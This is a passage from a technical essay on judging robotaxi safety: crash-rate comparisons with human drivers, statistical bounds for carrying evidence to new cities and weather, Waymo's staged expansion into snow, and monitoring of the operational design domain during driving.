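The reduction varies with the type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), but 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 rather than 169). In many front-to-rear crashes the robotaxi is the car in front, and it has limited control over a driver following too closely.

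A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) used the same methods on the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the paper's results as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, and the latest figures are 93% and 86%. The reductions have therefore persisted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, although nobody outside Waymo has yet published a comparable analysis of most of the later miles.

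### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), as a preprint in July 2026. The paper uses the same federal crash reports but a different method of making them comparable with police records.

They began with 1,692 reports from several companies, filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting the car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. About 22% of the incidents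 were counted as reportable, including those marked "maybe".

Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so only its rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, it was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

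The result depends heavily on the authors' judgement of which incidents people report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before this step. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the authors were wrong about 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents they set aside. As a rough check, 16% of the incidents set aside across all companies had reports that mentioned police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

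Smaller groups of crashes support much weaker conclusions. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate (4% in the news release), but this is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected, which suggests that the earlier figure was mostly noise.

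### Matching the human benchmark

A robotaxi's crash rate is hard to interpret without the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company could therefore make its cars in Phoenix look three times as safe by comparing them with human drivers in San Francisco instead of Phoenix.

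Both studies match the region and exclude motorways. Both also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's rate with the first figure would make the robotaxi look much worse than it is.

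Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, using a method by Chen and colleagues. It divides the city into areas and weights the human rate hᵢ in each by wᵢ, the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre, so they average 2.8 crashes per million miles overall. If a robotaxi drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the human benchmark for it is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A robotaxi with three crashes per million miles crashes slightly more often than the city average but 38% less often than people would on the same mix of streets.

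The choice of benchmark has a large effect in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and divides by 0.68 to correct for them, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. The same correction raises the IIHS figure for Phoenix from 1.33 to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still three and a half times the corrected figure. A likely reason is that the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

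Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the conditions its cars faced, but it relies on more modelling. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS method, applied to older data, gives 76%. Both reductions are large, but the choice of benchmark could make it impossible to tell whether a new version had improved the crash rate by 20%.

Neither study matches for weather or time of day, because the human mileage figures do not include them. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may only mean that robotaxis drive more at night.

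Critics also argue, according to Infobae, that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles addresses the age of the cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, only slightly smaller reductions than against all cars. The comparison still includes distracted drivers, which is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis improve on current traffic, but an attentive driver is a harder standard.

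### Deaths, unreported crashes and remote help

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not publish a separate rate for them, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS figures, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface roads in the areas studied, so they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal-crash rate as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. Two fatal crashes, a third of the expected number, would therefore fall just short of significance at 95% confidence. The RAND benchmark of 1.09 is not directly comparable because it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes motorways.

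Without the 32% correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons do not use this correction. However, 32% is a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ between San Francisco and Phoenix.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the robotaxi, so there were fewer people to injure. Airbag deployments do not depend on passengers, and their rate fell by just as much, which suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

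A Waymo car can request advice from a human in ambiguous situations, so its crash rate reflects the performance of the car and its remote staff together. That combined rate is the right measure for a passenger, but it does not show an engineer how often the software would have failed alone. The rate might also rise if each assistant had to serve twice as many cars or the mobile network went down. The effect of remote help is harder to study because the federal reports do not distinguish remote advice from remote driving.

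Even less is known about other companies' vehicles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without those companies' mileage, nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash.

### A good average with a recurrent failure

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still fail repeatedly in one rare condition. Suppose a certain kind of street flooding makes up one mile in 100,000. Suppose also that people have an injury crash once in every 10,000 such miles and a robotaxi has one in every 100, which is a hundred times the human rate. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would drive about 2,700 miles in that condition and have 27 injury crashes there, all with the same cause. Those crashes would raise its overall rate from 0.57 to 0.67 per million miles and reduce its advantage over human drivers from 85% to 82%.

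In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman calls such concentrations risk hot-spots and argues that they matter for public acceptance whatever the net failure rate is. He also thinks safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. He has a point, because an empty car that drives into a flood or a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes may injure nobody and so add nothing to the injury rate. Crash rates therefore measure safety much better than they measure reliability.

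Makers can look for hot-spots by calculating a separate rate for each condition in the ODD, but each rate then rests on fewer miles. To support the same claim about moderate rain, all of Kalra and Paddock's 3.9 million injury-free miles would have to be driven in moderate rain. If it falls on 1% of miles, the fleet has to drive 390 million miles in total. A comparison with people would also need human mileage in the rain, which Teoh and colleagues could not find. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted happened on wet roads, which could mean that the cars drive well in the wet or just that they seldom drove in it.

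## Carrying evidence to conditions that were not tested

Suppose the small-town robotaxi has driven for years without a serious crash, and its makers want to start a service in a second town, on the coast. It rains far more often there, and after evening showers a low sun shines on the wet roads. In the first town, the car has driven in low sun and on wet roads, but never both at once. The coast also gets snow, which the ODD currently excludes and the makers would like to add.

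Each change needs a different argument. For the extra rain, the makers can reweight their existing record. For low sun on wet roads, they must assume something about how two familiar conditions combine. For snow, they have no record, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Familiar conditions in new proportions

If condition i makes up a share qᵢ of the miles in the new town, and the car fails rᵢ times per mile in that condition, its overall failure rate there is:

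r = Σ qᵢrᵢ

For frequent failures, engineers can estimate each rᵢ from the old record and put in the new shares. The record may contain no serious crashes, in which case engineers need an upper bound instead.

Suppose the car has driven nᵢ miles in each condition i without a failure. If the failure rates rᵢ are constant, the probability of this record is e^(−Σ rᵢnᵢ). As with the 3/n bound, we keep every set of rates that gives the record a probability of at least 5%, that is, those with Σ rᵢnᵢ ≤ 3. The bound for the new town is the highest value of Σ qᵢrᵢ among these sets.

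The 3 works like a budget of expected failures that could have stayed hidden by luck. Spending one unit of it on condition i means setting rᵢ to 1/nᵢ, which adds qᵢ/nᵢ to the failure rate in the new town. In the worst case the whole budget goes to the condition where this ratio is largest, so at 95% confidence:

r ≤ 3 × max(qᵢ/nᵢ)

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives this result for nuclear reactor shutdown systems, which may face a different mix of emergencies in service than in testing.

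Suppose a fleet has driven 99 million dry miles and 1 million wet miles without a serious crash. In a city with the same mix, both ratios equal 1 in 100 million, and the bound is 3 crashes per 100 million miles. In a city where 20% of miles are wet, the wet ratio is 0.2/1,000,000, or 20 in 100 million, and the bound rises to 60 crashes per 100 million miles. The bound rises because the dry miles provide no evidence about the wet fifth of the driving, not because the cars have become worse. If the new city also has snow on even one mile in a thousand, and the fleet has no snow miles, the snow ratio has a zero denominator and there is no bound.

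To get back to 3 per 100 million in the wet city, the fleet needs 20 million clean wet miles, 19 million more than it has. Collecting those 19 million by ordinary driving there would take 95 million miles. Seeking out the rare condition on purpose takes much less testing. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, only 6 of them in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the formula raises the bound 51-fold. An exact calculation gives 40-fold; the formula overestimates the increase when a class has so few tests. Adding 300 tests of that class, a tenth more testing, limits the increase to a factor of 2.3.

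This assumes that the car fails at the same rate on a wet mile in either city, although "wet" may mean drizzle in one and downpours in the other. Engineers can split the category, but the bound may get worse. Suppose only 50,000 of the million wet miles were in heavy rain, and heavy rain makes up 5% of miles in the new city. The bound becomes 300 per 100 million, five times the earlier figure. Coarse categories therefore make the car look safer, so whoever assesses the claim should check how the maker chose them.

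### New combinations of familiar conditions

The car has driven no test miles in low sun on a wet road, so the reweighted bound does not cover that combination. Even if the car has almost never failed in low sun or on wet roads, it could still fail often when the two occur together, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The stopping distances assume a speed of 50 km/h and one second before the brakes act.

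| Conditions | Distance at which the car detects a pedestrian | Distance it needs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, overcast | 60 m | 28 m |
| Dry, low sun | 35 m | 28 m |
| Wet, overcast | 45 m | 38 m |
| Wet, low sun | 26 m | 38 m |

The car has seven metres to spare in either condition alone, but it cannot stop in time when both are present. The sun shortens the detection distance, the water shortens it further and lengthens the braking distance, and the two effects use up the same margin. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the failure rates in the first three rows.

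Underlying quantities, such as detection distance, are therefore better to carry over than failure rates. The 26 metres in the last row is based on the assumption that sun and rain each reduce the detection distance by a fixed proportion. The true distance could be shorter if wet asphalt reflects the sun into the cameras, but engineers can check this in a few evenings on a wet test track, whereas checking a crash rate would take millions of miles of driving.

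A new city is largely a new combination of familiar roads, junctions and weather, and insurers have to price liability there before any crashes have occurred. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes a model for setting these prices. The logarithm of the crash rate is a sum of terms for road types, junctions, weather, time of day, city and software version, so their effects on the crash rate multiply. Another term allows for a software version performing unusually well or badly in a particular city.

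Jang fitted the framework to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. For each area, the model combines the local record with an estimate based on the other areas. The weight on the local record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, always less than half. A new city has no local record, so its estimate depends on how closely it resembles the other areas.

Jang trained a small neural network on maps, census data and human crash records to measure how alike neighbourhoods are. Two neighbourhoods count as alike if human drivers have similar claim frequencies there, so downtown Phoenix can count as more like downtown Austin than its own suburbs. This is a sensible way to borrow evidence, but streets that are equally dangerous for human drivers may not be equally dangerous for an autonomous vehicle. For example, a street that floods twice a year might look ordinary in the human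 data. According to Jang's power analysis, it would take about twelve cities to detect whether the learned measure improves the predictions.

### Conditions the car has never met

Machine-learning theorists have studied how far a system's error can grow when it moves from a source domain, where engineers trained and tested it, to an unfamiliar target domain. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h, such as a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian, it bounds the target error:

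target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is easy to measure with labelled images. The distance d depends on how often two classifiers of the same type disagree in each domain, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains. It is twice the largest difference between the two domains' disagreement rates for any such pair. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images, because they only have to compare the classifiers' answers with each other.

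The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of this type achieves. That classifier is called h*.

The bound follows in three steps:

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target domain at most ½d more often than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

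Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus both errors of h*, which together make λ.

To see why λ matters, suppose two cities have identical streets, but the first allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping and the second does not. No sign mentions the rule, so the images are the same in both cities and d is zero. If 10% of scenes show a car waiting to turn right at a red light with the road clear, a planner that is perfect in the first city will be wrong about all of them in the second. Any planner that sees only the images must be wrong about each such scene in at least one of the cities, so λ is at least 10%.

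Engineers could not discover this from any number of unlabelled images of the second city. They need labels from the target domain to calculate λ, but with those labels they could measure the target error directly and would not need the bound. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small and warns against ignoring it. Some methods reduce d by transforming the data so that the two domains look alike, but the same paper points out that this also changes λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the distance to zero may not be enough.

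The theory is still useful for identifying the source of the difficulty. People recognise pedestrians with and without snow, so a classifier that does well in both conditions probably exists, and λ may be small. For snow, the problem is more likely to be d. If the classifiers are flexible enough to separate white streets from grey ones, ½d could approach 1, and an error bound of 100% is useless. In a country with different traffic rules, d may be small because the streets look familiar, but λ may be large because the correct behaviour has changed.

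In both cases, the bound is far too loose to support a safety claim. Even if ½d were only 0.01, the bound would allow one extra error in every hundred images, and serious crashes are many orders of magnitude rarer than that.

### Experiments in unseen cities and weather

Researchers can measure the loss in performance directly by training a model in one city and testing it in another. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images, after training on Boston alone. Its predicted path was off by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Its collision score rose from 0.01 in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 in the Singapore districts. Because that score varied about fivefold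 among the districts, a result from one part of Singapore could not safely be applied to another.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained an object detector on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. It scored 10.18 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and identifies objects. They then generated artificial street scenes in the style of Boston, using road layouts and object positions from the Singapore data so that the existing labels still applied. Adding these scenes to the training data raised the score to 13.06. Scenes in Singapore's style raised it only to 11.24, so much of the gain came from matching Boston's appearance. Even the higher score is too low to justify removing the driver.

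Other experiments give the planner the positions of vehicles and lanes, which leaves out the problem of recognising them. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner to imitate human drivers in Boston. In simulated nine-second scenarios in Singapore, it reached its goal 42% of the time. They then built a simulator from Singapore's road map, speed limits and traffic density, and let copies of the planner practise there together. Its success rate rose to more than 90%, without training on any recordings of Singapore drivers.

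*TerraZero* (2026) reports almost no loss in performance. A planner trained only in American cities scored 0.747 in Singapore on a measure of how closely its driving resembles human driving, compared with 0.748 for a planner whose training included Singapore. The first planner had learned to follow the local lanes rather than to keep right. The paper attributes this to training that randomly varied the vehicle's handling and rewarded progress along whatever road the planner was on.

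*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), at the other extreme, compares three planners trained in a single simulated town. In four unseen towns, their average success rates were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. Reliability and safety did not carry over equally well here. The planner with the lowest success rate also had the lowest average collision speed, at 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two.

To simulate bad weather, Fang and colleagues degraded the input with fog, changes of brightness and noise. Their remedy lets a model adjust itself while driving by comparing the car's predicted position with where it actually went and changing about 0.11% of the model's parameters. Under severe degradation, this recovered on average only 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed only 30% of the increase in collisions. Self-adjustment also creates a problem for reliability claims, because the adjusted model differs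 slightly from the one that engineers tested.

The loss in these experiments ranges from nearly zero to nearly total, depending on the model, its training and the measure. A company therefore can't apply a standard discount to its own record. Commercial systems also train on far more data than these research models. Wang and colleagues cite the British developer Wayve, which found that large models can drive without further training in cities close to their training data, but need local driving data where traffic patterns are distinctly different. This seems plausible, but a developer would still need a way to tell beforehand whether a city is close enough.

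### Physical reasoning and simulation

The stopping-distance calculation behind the rain rule also works for snow. If the robotaxi can brake at 2 m/s² on packed snow and detects a pedestrian at 20 metres in a snowfall, its speed limit is about 26 km/h. Assessors can calculate this limit without waiting for a crash, and it holds for any surface with at least that much grip.

Braking calculations are better at ruling out speeds than at showing that the remaining speeds are safe. A car travelling at 25 km/h can stop in time if it detects a pedestrian 20 metres away, but the braking formula cannot establish that the perception network will recognise a child in a white snowsuit at that distance. The detection distance has to be measured in real snow.

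Engineers can easily simulate snow, but a new condition is by definition outside the range in which they have validated the simulator. A simulated failure in snow is still worth investigating, but a success is weak evidence until track runs confirm it. A planner that practises in a simulator may also learn the simulator's peculiarities. Wang and colleagues measured the rise from 42% to 90% with simulated cars.

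Track testing and simulation work best together. Engineers can measure grip, detection distances and the build-up of snow on the sensors separately on a track, then use the results to simulate thousands of combinations. The simulations include only the effects the engineers thought of, so they would miss, for example, that people walk in the road after a snowfall because nobody has cleared the pavements, unless someone with experience of snowy winters mentions it.

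### Bootstrapping confidence through staged expansion

Most companies enter new conditions gradually. They start with a few cars and a human in the driving seat, then remove the human, then add cars and riders. The supervised stage limits the danger but produces little evidence about rare failures. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day for 90 days cover 180,000 miles. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 17 per million miles. That much driving can reveal a car that regularly misreads the local traffic lights, but not one that injures people slightly more often than human drivers do. When the supervisor intervenes, engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise.

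Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They ask how much further the fleet can operate with, say, a 95% probability of no accident, which is a more modest question than whether the failure rate is low enough. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

The simplest version starts from a prior confidence P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past operation without an accident. The probability of surviving k times as much again is then:

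[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Since nobody knows x, the method uses whichever value gives the lowest result. The table shows how much future operation each prior confidence supports.

| Prior confidence P | Further operation at 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 100 |

The fleet may grow, and a larger fleet covers the same miles in less time. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet will drive 5 times its past miles in only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period it has already operated. One clean year therefore supports roughly another year and a half. A sudden rise in production shortens this period further, until the larger fleet has built up its own record.

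Bishop and colleagues show that, for a car's first months on public roads, strong confidence in a very low accident rate has almost the same effect as confidence that the car has no faults, which they don't expect of such a car. In their example, an assessor has 80% confidence that accidents happen no more than once in 100 million km and wants a 90% chance of no accidents in the next stage of driving. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the accident-free driving before it, so one car can drive for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for about 4.3 months. A single accident in this phase destroys the confidence. They consider that a reasonable response to so early a crash, but the method stops being useful once a fleet is large enough to have occasional crashes even if it is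 safe.

The calculation is valid only if the car and its use stay the same, and the paper warns against using summer operation to predict winter. This seriously limits its use in a staged expansion. When the robotaxi first drives in snow, it has no past operation in snow, so any multiple of that operation is also zero. Confidence in the first snowy miles therefore depends entirely on the prior confidence, which has to come from track tests, simulation and physical reasoning.

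### Confidence that the new conditions are no worse

Bishop and colleagues suggest a way around the restriction. If the makers can show that a change has not made the car less reliable, they can treat the old record as though it came from the new situation, and any resulting error will be on the side of caution. For a change of environment, they must show that the new place is no harder for the car than the old one.

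The argument is reasonable for a move from winter to summer in the same city, the example used in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving there and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. It also assumes 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. The aim is to support the claim that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 in summer. Like earlier conservative Bayesian methods, the paper's method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits these assumptions.

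After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds less and less. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

That exchange rate seems to give old evidence much less weight than the reweighted bound does. If scenarios are classed as adverse or ordinary, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would count about 945 of the 1,000 winter scenarios as relevant to summer, because the mix changes so little. They assume that the car fails equally often in an adverse scenario in either season, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume only that summer is probably no worse overall. The two methods measure confidence differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the value of an old record depends mostly on how sure we are that its categories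 mean the same thing in the new conditions.

The 90% figure is the weak point. A fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% supports the belief that summer is easier, but the calculation does not derive the 90% from those percentages. Summer may also bring difficulties, such as crowds of cyclists, that the list of adverse scenarios leaves out.

Even if a new city is certainly no harder than the old one, starting from the same beliefs about the failure rate can make us overconfident, because a faulty car can be harder to detect in an easier environment. Suppose we are 80% sure that the car never fails in the old city and otherwise expect it to fail at ten times the permitted rate. We carry these beliefs over to the new city, where the car drives without failure for the distance in which a car at exactly the permitted rate would fail once on average. Our confidence that the car never fails then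 rises to more than 99.9%. But a faulty car might fail in the easier city at only 1.1 times the permitted rate, which is still too dangerous. It would have a 33% chance of driving that distance without a failure, so the justified confidence is about 92%.

### How Waymo enters new cities, freeways and snow

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the company's approach when it began driving in Miami without a human, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow. Waymo compares the system's performance in the new city with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. Where necessary, it refines the software, validates the change on the road and in simulation, and releases it to the fleet. This is a version of the no-worse argument, though the post does not specify how close to the baseline the performance must be. Waymo also conducts a formal safety review before deployment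 and has published the acceptance criteria separately. *Safe, Routine, Ready* adds that the peculiarities are becoming fewer with every city. That is encouraging, but five months later a robotaxi drove into a flooded street in San Antonio.

Waymo introduced its service in San Diego in stages. In January 2025 it began testing there with a human operator, as part of a programme that would send about ten vehicles to each new city (Engadget, *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025*, 2025). In July 2026 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless operation would soon begin there, at first for employees only. Public access started gradually on 2 September in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). An October instalment of *From the road* (2026) announced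 that the service was open to everyone.

The employee stage therefore lasted at most eight weeks. If the cars drove half a million miles (an invented figure) in that time without an injury crash, the upper bound on their injury crash rate would be 6 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its established cities is 3.77. The local record alone could not have been enough to show that the service was safer than human driving in San Diego. Most of the confidence in its safety had to come from the hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere, and so from the judgement that San Diego resembles those places. This judgement is fairly easy to accept, since Engadget describes San Diego as similar to cities where Waymo already operated.

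Extending an existing area is easier to justify because the new streets are often similar to those already covered. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). At that pace, the comparison with a baseline has to work well almost every time.

Moving from city streets to freeways is a larger change than moving to a new city. If the brakes act after one second and slow the car at 7 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop from 105 km/h, compared with 28 metres from 50 km/h. A collision before braking also involves more than four times the energy at the higher speed. The safety record on city streets is therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its crash comparison. In January 2025, Waymo gave employees driverless freeway rides in Los Angeles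 before offering them to other riders, as it had done in new cities. It suspended freeway service in May 2026 over flooded roads and construction zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026).

For snow, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps:

1. **Understanding the conditions:** the cars drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
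2. **Designing for them:** heating and cleaning equipment keeps the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and changes speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip.
3. **Validation:** engineers combine road driving, simulation and tests on closed courses, where the car loses traction on ice.
4. **Expansion:** the company sets guidelines on when its vehicles operate, based on local conditions.

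The plan uses nearly every argument described above because the snowy mileage is small. If the vehicles drove 50,000 snowy miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 60 per million snowy miles. That much driving can uncover common problems, such as a sensor that ices over, but a comparison with people's injury rates in snow would need far more. Slowing down when grip is low is probably the best-supported part of the plan, since the physics is simple and engineers can test it on a track.

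Waymo spent the winter of 2025–26 in Denver with humans in the driving seat, but the season was warm and dry. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its years of experience in snow and to data from snowier cities that season, on the grounds that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Waymo was also learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport.

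Sharing software across the fleet carries skills from one city to another, but it does not measure how well they work in the new city. Grip on packed snow is much the same in Minneapolis and Denver, but the cities differ in which streets they plough first and where meltwater freezes overnight. Denver's public service opened in September, so its first winter with riders would be the first chance to compare many of these predictions with what happens on the city's streets. Until that comparison is made, the safest use of evidence from other cities is to start with light snow on ploughed roads and keep the cars parked in anything worse.

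## Detecting the edge of the domain during operation

Keeping a robotaxi parked is easy when heavy snow is already falling in the morning, but handling light snow that thickens while the car is carrying a passenger is harder. The car has to notice that a condition of its ODD is about to fail and respond safely in time. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the standard for describing an ODD, does not cover how a car should monitor the ODD's attributes, so makers have to find their own methods.

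### From measurement to response

Monitoring is a loop that repeats for as long as the car drives:

1. Measure each attribute in the ODD.
2. Estimate the current operational domain (COD) from the measurements, with its uncertainty.
3. Compare the estimate with the ODD.
4. Predict whether the car will leave the ODD, and when.
5. Restrict speed or manoeuvres, hand over to a human, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

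Suppose the small-town robotaxi, which needs visibility of at least 150 metres, is driving in fog. Its camera estimates 180 metres, with a standard error of 30, and a roadside weather station measures 150, with a standard error of 15. The station's standard error is half the camera's, so its reading gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 156 metres, with a standard error of about 13. That is inside the ODD, but if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 33% chance that the true visibility is below 150 metres. If the makers tolerate only a 5% chance, the car may continue only while the estimate is at least 172 metres.

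Prediction would have given the car an earlier warning. Suppose the estimate was 200 metres eleven minutes ago and has fallen by 4 metres a minute since. Eleven minutes ago, the car had seven minutes left before the estimate reached 172 metres, so it could have finished a five-minute trip but should have refused a twelve-minute one.

The mildest response is to restrict what the car does. If dirt on a camera means the robotaxi detects a pedestrian in moderate rain at 12 metres instead of 20, its speed limit under the stopping-distance formula falls from 30 km/h to about 23. If the car can no longer detect oncoming cars at 140 metres, it can choose a route without unprotected left turns. The makers could also add a conditional limit that lets the car drive in thicker fog at lower speeds, but they would need evidence for it first.

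### What the car can sense and what others have to report

Some attributes are easy to measure on board and others nearly impossible. In *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles*, a study for Europe's national road authorities, Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues (2023) argue that measuring every attribute on board may not be economically or technically feasible, and propose combining the car's sensors with outside sources. For motorways, they give high priority to 40 local conditions: 16 for weather, light and the road surface, nine for traffic and operations, eight for digital support, and seven for the road itself.

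For the small-town robotaxi, the division might look like this:

| Attribute | What the car can sense | What an outside source can add |
|---|---|---|
| Location and own speed | Both, with a map and satellite positioning | Road closures and map changes |
| Rain | Rain at the car now | Gauges and radar for the streets ahead |
| Visibility | A rough estimate from the camera | A weather station's reading |
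| Standing water | That water covers the road | Depth, from a gauge at the dip |
| Ice | Air temperature, and grip when the wheels slip | Road-surface sensors and reports from other vehicles |
| Street lights | Whether nearby lamps are on | The town's list of faults |

Outside sources are most useful for conditions the car has not yet reached. Kulmala and colleagues give the example of a fog bank. An approaching car may be unable to judge how severe the fog is, but a roadside station can measure it. On motorways, forward sensors also have difficulty telling a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a sign, so a traffic jam warning lets the car slow down gently before its sensors confirm the queue.

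A car that relies on outside information also has to treat the connection as a condition of its ODD. CEDR (2022), the association of European road directors, notes that missing or poor information can cause an ODD exit. Kulmala and colleagues recommend that such information services be available 99% of the time, which allows up to 88 hours of outages a year. If the robotaxi had no substitute for the service, it would have to stop during those hours even in clear, dry weather.

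### How delay and error change the safety margin

Kulmala and colleagues set quality targets for around 2035, when they expect enough connected vehicles to supply much of the data. For bad weather, a service should report a critical change within 5 minutes in 95% of cases, with values within 10% of the truth and locations accurate to 100 metres. Transferring the data should take less than a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second but more than 4 kilometres in 5 minutes, so detecting a change such as fog sooner matters far more than transferring the data faster.

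Delay and error both raise the reading that the robotaxi needs. If visibility is falling by 4 metres a minute and the reading may be t minutes old and 10% too high, the car needs a reported visibility of at least:

1.1 × (150 + 4t)

For a reading that is 5 minutes old, this comes to 187 metres. Under the same targets, routine weather updates may be up to 20 minutes apart, and for a reading that old the figure is 253 metres. The extra margin reduces service, because the robotaxi would stay parked in visibility that its ODD permits.

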